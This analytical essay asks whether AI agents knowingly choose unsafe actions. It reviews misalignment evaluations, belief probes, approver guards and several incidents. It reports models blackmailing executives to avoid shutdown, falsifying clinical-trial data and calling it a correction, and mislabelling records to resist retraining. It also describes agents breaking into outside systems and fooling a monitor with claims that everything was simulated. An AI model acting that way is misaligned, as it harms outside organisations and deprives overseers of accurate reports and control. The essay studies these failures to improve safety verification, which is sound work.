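In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested models from several developers in fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, a model that handles a company's email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Many models threatened to expose the affair, and the highest blackmail rate was 96% (Nolan, 2025, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*). *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) notes that some models acknowledged an ethical violation in their reasoning and went ahead anyway.

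The researchers also sorted the runs of one model, Claude Opus 4, by what it wrote about the scenario. It used blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it said the scenario was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was being tested. A model that thinks it is being tested has little reason to believe that anyone will be hurt, so the runs in which it took the danger to be real bear most directly on the requirement.

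The comparison does not show that the stated belief caused the difference, because nobody assigned the model one belief or the other. Later evidence is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 so that it voiced less suspicion of being tested. The model then misbehaved more in some cases. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding that saying they are being tested has little effect on what reasoning models do.

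A model may mention testing without having a settled belief that it is being tested. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, found that models often mention a possible test, continue the task, and later reason confidently as if the situation were real.

According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model released since October 2025 has scored zero on this blackmail test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) show in *Teaching Claude Why* why such a score needs careful interpretation. When they trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations, its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also gave ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

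Training on a much smaller set of examples, in which the assistant advised people about their own dilemmas, worked equally well and also improved behaviour in a broader audit. Training on scenarios like the test improved behaviour on the test but did not improve it as much elsewhere. A model can therefore learn to behave well in a familiar kind of dilemma and still do what it judges harmful in an unfamiliar one. Kutasov and his co-workers also found that Claude misbehaved more often when the scenario gave it another name, so a result for one role may not apply to another.

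Written reasoning can also omit what matters most. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave models a scenario in which a company founder wants to hide a suspicious payment to himself from investors. They ran each model 20 times and counted the runs in which it altered company records in a way that could conceal evidence. DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. The researchers warn against using these counts to rank models because they had searched for scenarios that produce failures.

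In one run, GPT-5.5 read the line that recorded the payment and later removed it at the founder's request, without writing that this might conceal fraud. In another run of the same scenario, it identified the problem and refused to send the misleading notice to investors. It was therefore able to recognise the harm, but the first run does not show whether it did. Removing the line would violate the requirement only if it had.

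### Breaking a rule after writing it down

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that agents know about a rule when they break it. It tests 12 openly available models on office tasks in simulated organisations. In each task, a rule blocks the goal. For example, a payment may need two signatures but have only one. The user has no authority to waive the rule, and everyone who does is away, so the agent must either break the rule or leave the task unfinished and report back.

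The researchers varied where the rule appeared and whether they told the agent to keep going until the task was finished, with up to six automatic reminders.

| Where the rule appeared | Violations without the instruction to keep going | Violations with it |
|---|---|---|
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| In the user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |

In 98.3 per cent of violations under the instruction to keep going, the text of the document's rule had appeared in the agent's context before it first used a work tool. Another language model classified a sample of the runs. In 87 of 98 violations of document rules, the agent had written the rule in its reasoning before it acted. These results rule out ignorance of the rule as the usual explanation. Unlike answers to questions asked afterwards, they show what information the agent had when it acted.

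An agent that writes "two signatures are required" may still not believe that paying with one would be harmful. In 83 per cent of the violations in the sample, the agent gave the user's goal as its reason, so it may have wrongly concluded that the user's request outranked the document. The large gap between the two rows of the table supports this interpretation, since the same models usually obeyed the same rule when the user stated it. If the interpretation is correct, many violations involve a false belief about authority, which engineers could try to correct directly.

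With the instruction to keep going, the rate at which models violated document rules ranged from 1.0 per cent for GLM 5.3 to 89.7 per cent for gpt-oss-120b. Some good scores reflect an inability to do the work. For example, the smaller gpt-oss-20b often used no work tools.

### Asking the model to judge its own actions

Researchers can also ask a model directly whether an action is wrong. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) asked models this after they had acted, in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*. The benchmark first appeared in December 2025, and its current version tests models from 2026. It has 40 scenarios, each with a performance target that the agent can reach only by breaking an ethical, legal or safety constraint. Each scenario has two versions, one that instructs the agent to reach the target and one that only makes clear that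 much depends on it.

In one scenario, an agent recruits patients for a clinical trial and has to invite at least 50 a day. The database contains 55 patients, but only 30 qualify. The other 25 have a test result of 10.5, just above the limit of 10.0. The model MiniMax-M2.7 decided that these results "might be data entry errors", overwrote all 25 and reported that it had corrected the data.

Four language models scored each run for severity, and Li and colleagues used the median score to decide whether the run contained an intentional violation. They then asked each model to judge its own runs. The table includes six of the 12 models.

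| Model | Runs with a violation | Share of those violations that the model later judged unethical |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | no violations to judge |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.2% | 82.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28.8% | 60.9% |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 28.8% | 95.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8% | 88.6% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.8% | 93.9% |

Across all the models, 298 runs contained violations, and in 247 of them (83 per cent) the model that committed the violation condemned it. Newer models had lower violation rates than their predecessors in five product families and higher rates in four. One of the increases was from 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.1 to 21.2 per cent for GPT-5.5.

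These answers show that the models can recognise wrongdoing, but not that they recognised it when they acted. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes the general point using a guessing game in which a model holds a secret. Questioning the model afterwards reveals what it favours now, which the question itself may have changed. A model judging a run also has the complete record and no target to meet. Interpreting the 83 per cent would also require knowing how often the models condemn their own harmless runs, because a model that condemned everything would score 100 per cent.

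If the agent in the clinical trial really believed that the 25 results were errors, it did not believe it was falsifying data. Li and colleagues call its reasoning specious because nothing in the records suggested a mistake. An agent that adopts whatever belief makes its plan acceptable can always meet the requirement, so engineers also have to examine how it forms its beliefs.

Reblitz-Richardson's experiment avoids hindsight by asking the model about the action in a separate conversation that doesn't depend on what the model did. It uses 248 short scenarios. In one, the average emergency wait at Dana's hospital is 38 minutes, but a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's, requires a figure below 30 minutes. One conversation describes the situation in the third person and asks which option Dana should choose. Another tells the model it is Dana and asks it to choose from the same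 options. The small open model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently judged that Dana should enter the true figure, but when it played Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

In one in five of the scenarios that passed screening, OLMo-3 took the action it had judged wrong. It did so less often in matching scenarios without the pressure. Of five models, only OLMo-3 and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed this gap. Tulu 3, which another organisation trained from the same starting network as Meta's model, did not. This suggests that the later stages of training determine whether the gap appears.

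The two conversations also differed in that the model reasoned before it judged but had to reply with a single letter when it acted. Both models with the gap chose the violation less often when they first reasoned about what was at stake. Part of the gap may therefore be more like a hasty choice than a deliberate one, and the requirement concerns deliberate choices. However, in scenarios where following a written rule would harm someone absent, reasoning moved OLMo-3 towards following the rule.

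### Wrong labels that a model thinks are justified

In another experiment, Lynch and colleagues changed the consequences of an action while keeping the facts the same. They used 18 records in which an AI system had refused its operator's instruction on ethical grounds, for instance because the work would support mass surveillance. They asked models to label each record by whether the system had followed the instruction. The correct answer was always no.

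When told that "no" labels would be used to train future models out of such behaviour, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6 per cent of cases. When told instead that "yes" labels would be used to discourage the behaviour they described, it gave the wrong label in 16.7 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74.4 to 3.3 per cent. Only the stated use of the labels had changed, so the expected consequences must have caused the difference. In some of their written reasoning, the models acknowledged the refusal and then explained why they would not label it as one.

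A stricter definition of the labels reduced Mythos Preview's errors to 6.7 per cent, mostly because the model declined to give any label. When the prompt explicitly offered the option to decline, Claude models still chose the wrong label in 4.4 to 26.7 per cent of cases. Models from other developers made far fewer errors, but the records all concerned values that Claude models tend to defend, so this does not show that those models are generally more honest.

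This behaviour is compatible with the requirement. The models appear to have judged that an accurate label would do harm, and they avoided giving it. They did violate a rule of honesty, like the one AJPF verified for the satellite that reports its position only if it believes the report. An agent that never does what it believes to be unsafe may deceive people because it believes the truth would be unsafe, so engineers need to state and test honesty as a separate property.

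### Signals inside the network

A more direct approach is to look for beliefs in the network itself. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers record the activations for statements they know to be true or false, then train a simple program called a probe to distinguish the true statements from the false ones. If the probe also works on new statements, the activations contain information about truth.

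*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a version close to AJPF's belief operator. Its agent moves around a grid with a key and a door. Three probes estimate the agent's beliefs about where it is, whether it has the key, and whether the door is open. Each probe reads 8,640 numbers just before the model starts to reason and again just before it acts, so researchers can compare a belief at the start of a decision with the belief at the moment of action. They could not do this by questioning the agent afterwards. The probes return probabilities, so someone still has to decide how high a probability must be to count as belief.

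Probes for truth in general are less dependable. Researchers often score a probe by how often it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports scores above 0.95 for probes tested on the kind of material they were trained on. But ordinary probes failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on another unusual kind of lying scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so it usually ranked false statements above true ones. A single probe trained on every kind of material did well on all of them, but it might still fail on a kind left out of its training.

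*Believe It or Not* (2025) implanted false facts in models, either through instructions or by further training on made-up documents, and used probes to test whether the models believed them. Standard probes classified the implanted claims as true and the real facts they contradicted as false, as they should if the model had come to believe the claims. A stricter probe, trained to separate implanted claims from real knowledge, classified most of the implanted claims as false. The same model therefore appears to believe a claim or not, depending on the probe. If the claim were "this chemical is harmless" and the model gave someone a poisonous dose, the two probes would disagree about whether the model believed the chemical was safe.

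One explanation is that probes detect something close to truth rather than truth itself. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is, and *Not One Belief* (2026) warns that a probe can learn the task without revealing what the network represents.

The tests also tend to leave out false beliefs. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's default belief as what it consistently answers when it plays a helpful assistant with no reason to lie. The test runs each question five times and discards those the model answers incorrectly. This is sensible for a study of lying, but it makes every belief in the test true. The requirement depends on distinguishing an agent that knowingly causes harm from one that is mistaken, so a probe also has to work when the agent's beliefs are false.

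*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four criteria for calling an internal pattern a belief: accuracy, coherence with other beliefs, uniformity across subjects, and use. Use means that the pattern has to affect what the model does, which researchers can test by changing the pattern and checking whether the model's behavior changes.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports such a test of whether models register that they are being evaluated. In all six models, a probe could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones, with scores above 0.7. Yet the models almost never mentioned a test, and the probe's reading for each prompt had almost no relation to what the model wrote (the correlation never exceeded 0.19, where 1 would be perfect agreement). When the researchers pushed the activations of four models towards the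 "test" side, three of them mentioned testing more often, so the pattern the probe detects can influence what a model writes.

The written reasoning and the decoded signal often support different conclusions about whether one of these models believed it was in a test. The same could happen with the belief that an action is unsafe, and nobody has an independent record of what the model believed to check them against.

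### A separate program that approves each action

Engineers can avoid the problem by giving the final decision to a second program whose beliefs they can read. The learned agent proposes an action, and a small BDI program, the approver, carries out the action only if it believes the action is safe. AJPF could prove the permit rule for the approver as it did for the cruise-control agent, and the proof would hold whatever the learned agent proposed.

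Parts of this design already exist. Benjumea and colleagues' stopping agent can override a nuclear inspection robot's navigation software, and Bremner and colleagues' ethical layer selects among tasks that another controller suggests. *Towards Responsible AI* develops related programs called shields, which prevent a decision-maker from taking unsafe actions. It uses them to keep simulated cars from hitting other road users, and extends them to handle delayed observations.

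The proof about the approver assumes that every action passes through it and that its belief `safe` is true whenever it holds that belief. It also assumes that someone has defined `safe` for every action the agent might propose. This is feasible for a robot that can only move and stop. But an email agent can write any message, and some component has to read each one before the approver can believe it is safe to send. If that component is another language model, AJPF can verify the approver, but whether harmful messages get through depends on an unverified model.

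Physical tests also remain necessary. Farrell and colleagues describe a system for grasping space debris in which separate monitoring programs detected faults that engineers had introduced on purpose. The same experiments revealed hardware limitations that had not appeared in simulation.

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose a guard that uses many theories of how the world works. Each theory τ has a weight P(τ), which the guard updates as data D arrives, and each gives a probability h(τ) that a proposed action will cause harm. One theory, τ*, is true, but it isn't known which. Trusting only the theory with the most weight could be disastrous if one with less weight correctly predicts a catastrophe.

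Their solution is to look for a theory that is both plausible and alarming. The reasoning has three steps:

1. If τ* is true, the data is unlikely ever to count heavily against it. With probability at least 1 − δ, its weight never falls below δ times its starting weight, P(τ*).
2. The system finds the theory with the largest product of current weight and predicted harm, P(τ|D) × h(τ). That product is at least as large as the one for the true theory.
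3. Together, these give a limit on the true probability of harm:

h(τ*) ≤ max P(τ|D)h(τ) / (δP(τ*))

Suppose the true theory started with a weight of 0.1 and δ is 0.05, so the denominator is 0.005. If the largest product is 0.00001, the true risk is at most 0.2 per cent, and a guard that accepts risks up to 1 per cent would allow the action. If the largest product is 0.005 or more, the limit is 100 per cent or higher, so it does not constrain the risk. The guard would block the action even if it were harmless.

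The inequality is a theorem, but it assumes that the true theory is among those the system considers and that the system knows, or at least doesn't overestimate, that theory's starting weight. If no theory includes the possibility that a bridge is corroded, the calculation may return a low risk for driving a lorry across it. Someone also has to define harm precisely enough for every theory to predict it, and the system has to find the largest product exactly. For a realistic number of theories, a neural network would probably have to estimate that product, and the theorem doesn't cover errors in the estimate. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to turn these results into a practical guard.

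With either guard, the proof concerns what the guard believes, and the learned agent may have information that the guard lacks. Suppose a delivery robot's network has detected a child behind a parked van, but the approver's sensors show a clear path. The approver lets the robot proceed and meets the requirement, although a probe might show that the network had detected the child. If engineers passed the probe's output to the approver as a percept, the approver could refuse the action, but only if the probe had read the network correctly.

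## What accident investigations show about false beliefs and knowing choices

In the 2013 argument, an agent's knowing choices take priority. If such choices rarely cause harm in practice, engineers who verify them are guarding against a rare fault. Investigators have published detailed accounts of a few incidents involving autonomous systems. For each incident, we can ask what the system believed, what it chose, and whether meeting the requirement would have prevented the harm.

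None of these systems was a BDI agent, so each answer relies on a stand-in for belief. For the cars, the stand-in is the driving software's record of nearby objects and their predicted paths. For the language models, it is mainly what they wrote while working and how they answered questions.

### A test car that delayed braking

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated the crash. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her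 until the crash, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

The software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", and used the label to predict where the object would go. It first labelled Herzberg a vehicle, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reports that the label then changed several times. The design made these changes dangerous:

- When an object's label changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions, so it lost the evidence that Herzberg was moving steadily across the road.
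- It generally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to travel along that lane.
- It treated an "other" object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.
- It could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

For most of the 5.6 seconds, the software had the false belief that nothing would cross the car's path. Driving on at 44 mph was consistent with that belief, so it met the requirement. The car was about 110 metres away when it first detected her, and it needed about 41 metres to stop, even though Uber limited the software's braking to 7 metres per second squared and how quickly braking could increase to 5 metres per second cubed.

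Shortly before the impact, the software determined that a collision was imminent, which triggered its emergency procedure. Uber defined an emergency as any situation where preventing a collision would take harder or more sudden braking than the software's limits allowed. When the software detected one, it delayed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when this delay began. If the danger remained after the delay, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that would still avoid the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually.

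These rules worked badly together. An emergency was defined as a situation in which the permitted braking could not prevent a collision. A second later, a car at this speed would be 20 metres closer to the hazard, so the permitted braking could be enough only if the hazard had moved or the first estimate had been wrong. In many real emergencies, therefore, the software would never have braked hard.

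During the delay, the software had something close to a belief that a collision was coming, and the car kept going. If carrying on counts as an action, this violates the veto rule. A model checker could have found the violation in a suitable model of the software by testing whether the car always brakes when it believes a collision is imminent. But Uber would have learned nothing new from the counterexample, because its engineers had added the delay on purpose. They worried that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres, and they relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies.

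Meeting the requirement might not have prevented the collision, but it could have made it less severe. The police calculated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. One extra second of braking at that rate would have cut its speed by about 20 mph.

The people who designed the system made the clearest knowing choice. They knew that the car would wait before braking in an emergency, and they disabled Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking while Uber's software was driving. They did not choose to hurt anyone, and unnecessary hard braking is dangerous too. Under the law's grades of fault, the question would be whether they took an unjustifiable risk, which depends on how far they could rely on the operator. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Uber had reduced its operators to one per car less than five months earlier. The NTSB found that Uber had not adequately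 recognised that people who supervise automated cars tend to stop paying attention.

The NTSB does not assign blame. It found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even if that will only soften a collision. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. At 44 mph, a car travels about 79 metres in four seconds, nearly twice the distance this car needed to stop. If Uber was right, correcting the false belief would have helped Herzberg far more than removing the delay alone.

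### A robotaxi that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, which found that the taxi could not have predicted the accident. The taxi slowed slightly, hit the woman, and ran over her with its left wheel before it stopped.

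It then made things worse. Instead of staying where it was, it drove about 20 feet (6 metres) towards the kerb at 7.7 mph, dragging her underneath. Exponent identified three errors behind this decision:

- The software mistook a frontal impact for one on the side.
- It lost track of the woman. Carrier Management (2024) reports that most of her body was outside the view of the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs, but it did not classify or track her.
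- It did not register that the taxi was already in the lane next to the kerb.

Pulling over was meant as a safety measure, since a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash. Cruise explained in its recall notice to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, that the car's response to a collision depended on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The taxi met the requirement because it chose the response that its designers considered safe for the situation it falsely believed it was in.

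A permit rule could have prevented the dragging, but only if it required positive evidence that nobody was under or in front of the taxi. Cruise said the taxi had determined the collision to be a side impact with the pedestrian. If the software registered that it had hit a person, it should have stayed still because it did not know where she was. Engineers could verify that, after a collision that may involve a person, the car does not move until it believes the person is clear of it. With this property, the taxi would have stayed still even though it was wrong about the side of the impact.

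It is less clear than in the Uber case that the designers made a knowing choice. They decided in advance that the car should pull over after some collisions, and they relied on an uncertain judgement about the impact to determine which ones. The notice for the recall, which affected 950 vehicles according to NHTSA, describes the danger to a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. Cruise filed the notice after the accident, so it does not show whether anyone had foreseen the danger.

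The evidence is also less independent. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its response to the crash, and Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients include Cruise and General Motors.

### Models that took the real internet for a simulation

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Each happened during a test that required a model to find a piece of secret information on a fictional company's computer. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

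Anthropic first described three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It attributed them mainly to operational failures and said the models appeared to believe the real systems were part of the simulation. If so, the models were "innocent" in the sense of the 2013 argument. In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

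In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Anthropic thinks they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One of these systems leaked a password, which the model used to enter that company's live database.

Mythos 5 kept writing during the run that its surroundings were simulated. At one point it noted that a website's defences looked like those of the real internet, and that uploading the package there would be a real attack and would be wrong. It then decided it was probably in a simulation and carried on.

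Anthropic tested this stated belief in several ways:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Show separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own | They judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so after only 1% of its actions. |
| Replay the decision to upload the package, with added signs that the internet was real | The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead in about 45% either way. |
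| State outright that the target was on the public internet | The model never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. |
| Pause the run at different points and ask about effects on real systems | The model acknowledged possible effects in up to 88% of answers around the time it committed to the plan, and in almost none by the time it published the package. |

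The gap between 79 and 1 per cent is not conclusive by itself. The original model had been told that there was no internet access, which gave it some reason to expect a simulation, while the copies saw each piece of evidence without that instruction. The change over time is harder to excuse, because the model became less willing to say that its actions might affect anyone as it gained more evidence that its surroundings were real.

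Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified what it was already doing. Anthropic also calls the model reckless, because the model kept pursuing the task even when that could cause harm. Using tools that read the model's internal activity, Anthropic found weak evidence that the model had doubts it did not write down. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

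### Why discounted evidence escapes the requirement

The requirement restricts which actions an agent may choose given its beliefs, but not how it forms those beliefs. Suppose an agent concludes that its targets are simulated whenever the alternative would mean giving up its task. It never believes that an attack would hurt anyone, so it never chooses an attack that it believes to be unsafe. Every run therefore satisfies the veto rule, □(A attack → ¬B unsafe). The permit rule also allows the attacks if the agent takes "this is a simulation" as grounds for believing `safe`.

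A human driver who convinced themselves that every pedestrian was a shadow would also satisfy the requirement, but people would still call that driver reckless for explaining away the evidence. An agent that discounts evidence can likewise meet the requirement while failing the 2013 argument's own standard for a safe person, which is to consider all the available information.

Treating beliefs as yes or no also hides the remaining risk. When Anthropic's researchers paused Mythos 5 and asked how likely it was that its target was real, its estimate was 5 per cent. When they asked why it was proceeding anyway, it lowered the estimate to 1 or 2 per cent. An agent that accepts a 5 per cent risk of attacking a stranger's system 20 times will, on average, attack one. When asked why it was proceeding in cases where it had admitted some possibility of harm, Mythos 5 insisted there was none 56 per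 cent of the time and stopped or limited its actions 7 per cent of the time.

Monitors that accept an agent's account of its beliefs have the same weakness. Anthropic gave a record of the incident to a monitoring program designed partly to catch unusually reckless behaviour. The program flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning and left its actions and their results, the program flagged about 50 per cent.

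Engineers can check that a BDI program turns every hazard report into a belief if the report is a single percept such as `hazard`. Mythos 5 received hundreds of ambiguous clues, and there was no predefined rule for how many of them should change its beliefs.

Requiring the agent to investigate first is not enough either. In another of the incidents, an unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real, and concluded that it was in a complete replica. While testing, it treated 31 per cent of the evidence as pointing to a real system, whereas a separate copy of the model judged that 66 per cent did. The model broke into an unrelated organisation's system, and stopped later when it recognised a real company's name. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of attempts.

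A more promising remedy is to reduce the agent's incentive to reach the convenient conclusion. When Anthropic changed the instructions so that the research model could end a broken task without penalty, the model gave up every time within four turns of losing its original target.

The other two incidents fit the original explanation better. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that it was attacking a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, but it assumed that the company had agreed to take part. In replays, warnings that access was not permitted reduced its actions against the company from about 69 to 23 per cent, and an explicit prohibition stopped them. Its belief about permission therefore seems to have affected what it did. But it rarely questioned that belief, and whenever researchers asked who had given permission, it conceded that nobody had.

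An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own task impossible. It tried eight times to end the test, but the command did not work. It then broke into an outside system that it believed was part of the exercise.

Human decisions also contributed to these incidents. People told the models that they had no internet access when the models did. Anthropic had also trained two versions of Mythos 5, the first with tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure when something legitimately blocked it. Employees found the second version, trained without these tasks, much more usable, and Anthropic released it even though it did slightly worse on alignment tests. The company now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake.

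### Agents that knew the attack was outside their task

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Each agent's task was to break into a particular program through a specified weakness, but many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI invited the evaluation organisation METR to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

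METR had AI programs classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the program that scored the test, or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. They were interested in scoring partly because they falsely believed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained the answers. METR understands that OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the answers would have been accepted. This false belief explains why the agents thought the attack would be useful, but it does not mean that they thought it was allowed.

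In a sample of 10 to 30 records, METR found strong evidence that agents often recognised they were doing something unintended. It found no agent that had concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of its task. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, but then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

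Ethical doubts rarely changed the agents' behaviour much. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and decided not to join. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept using stolen credentials. METR searched all the records and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

Whether these agents violated the requirement depends on what counts as unsafe. An agent might believe that a break-in is unauthorised but does no harm. If engineers define "unsafe" to include entering other people's systems without permission, many of these agents chose an action they believed to be unsafe, and an agent that met the requirement would have stayed out. Of the incidents described here, this one most strongly supports the 2013 argument. Better information about Hugging Face would not have helped, because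 the agents already knew that it was outside their task.

METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, and some of the attacking agents were running the same model. METR warns that Sol often adopted the agents' point of view uncritically and may have made their reasoning look better than it was. This bias would be more likely to make METR miss knowing choices than report ones that didn't happen. METR also did not check the classification of motives in detail, so the exact counts matter less than the general pattern.

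### Classifying the cases

Three of the seven cases involve more than one type of failure. The table includes a design decision only where the evidence connects it directly to the harm.

| Case | Type of failure | Would meeting the requirement have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Uber test car | False belief, then a design decision to delay braking | Probably not the collision, but it could have reduced the speed of impact |
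| Cruise taxi | False belief, and a design decision about when to pull over | No |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Discounted evidence, and a design decision about training | No, if its stated belief was genuine |
| Anthropic's research model | Discounted evidence | No |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | False belief about permission, which it did not check | No |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | False belief that the system was part of the exercise | No |
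| OpenAI agents | Knowing choice | Yes, if "unsafe" includes unauthorised break-ins |

Seven cases cannot show how common each type of failure is. The count is also partly arbitrary because the table treats about 700 OpenAI agents as one case. Counting each agent separately would make knowing choices look by far the most common type.

The cases are also unusual. The two road accidents drew wide attention because people were badly hurt. The language models were instructed to attack computers as part of a test, and they ran without the safeguards that normally accompany released models. Language models also write down reasoning that investigators can read, so their knowing choices are easier to identify than a car's.

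When an agent refuses a dangerous action because it believes the action is unsafe, there is usually no accident to investigate. The table therefore cannot show how much harm the requirement prevents in systems that meet it. It also does not test the proofs described earlier, because nobody had formally verified that any of these systems met the requirement.
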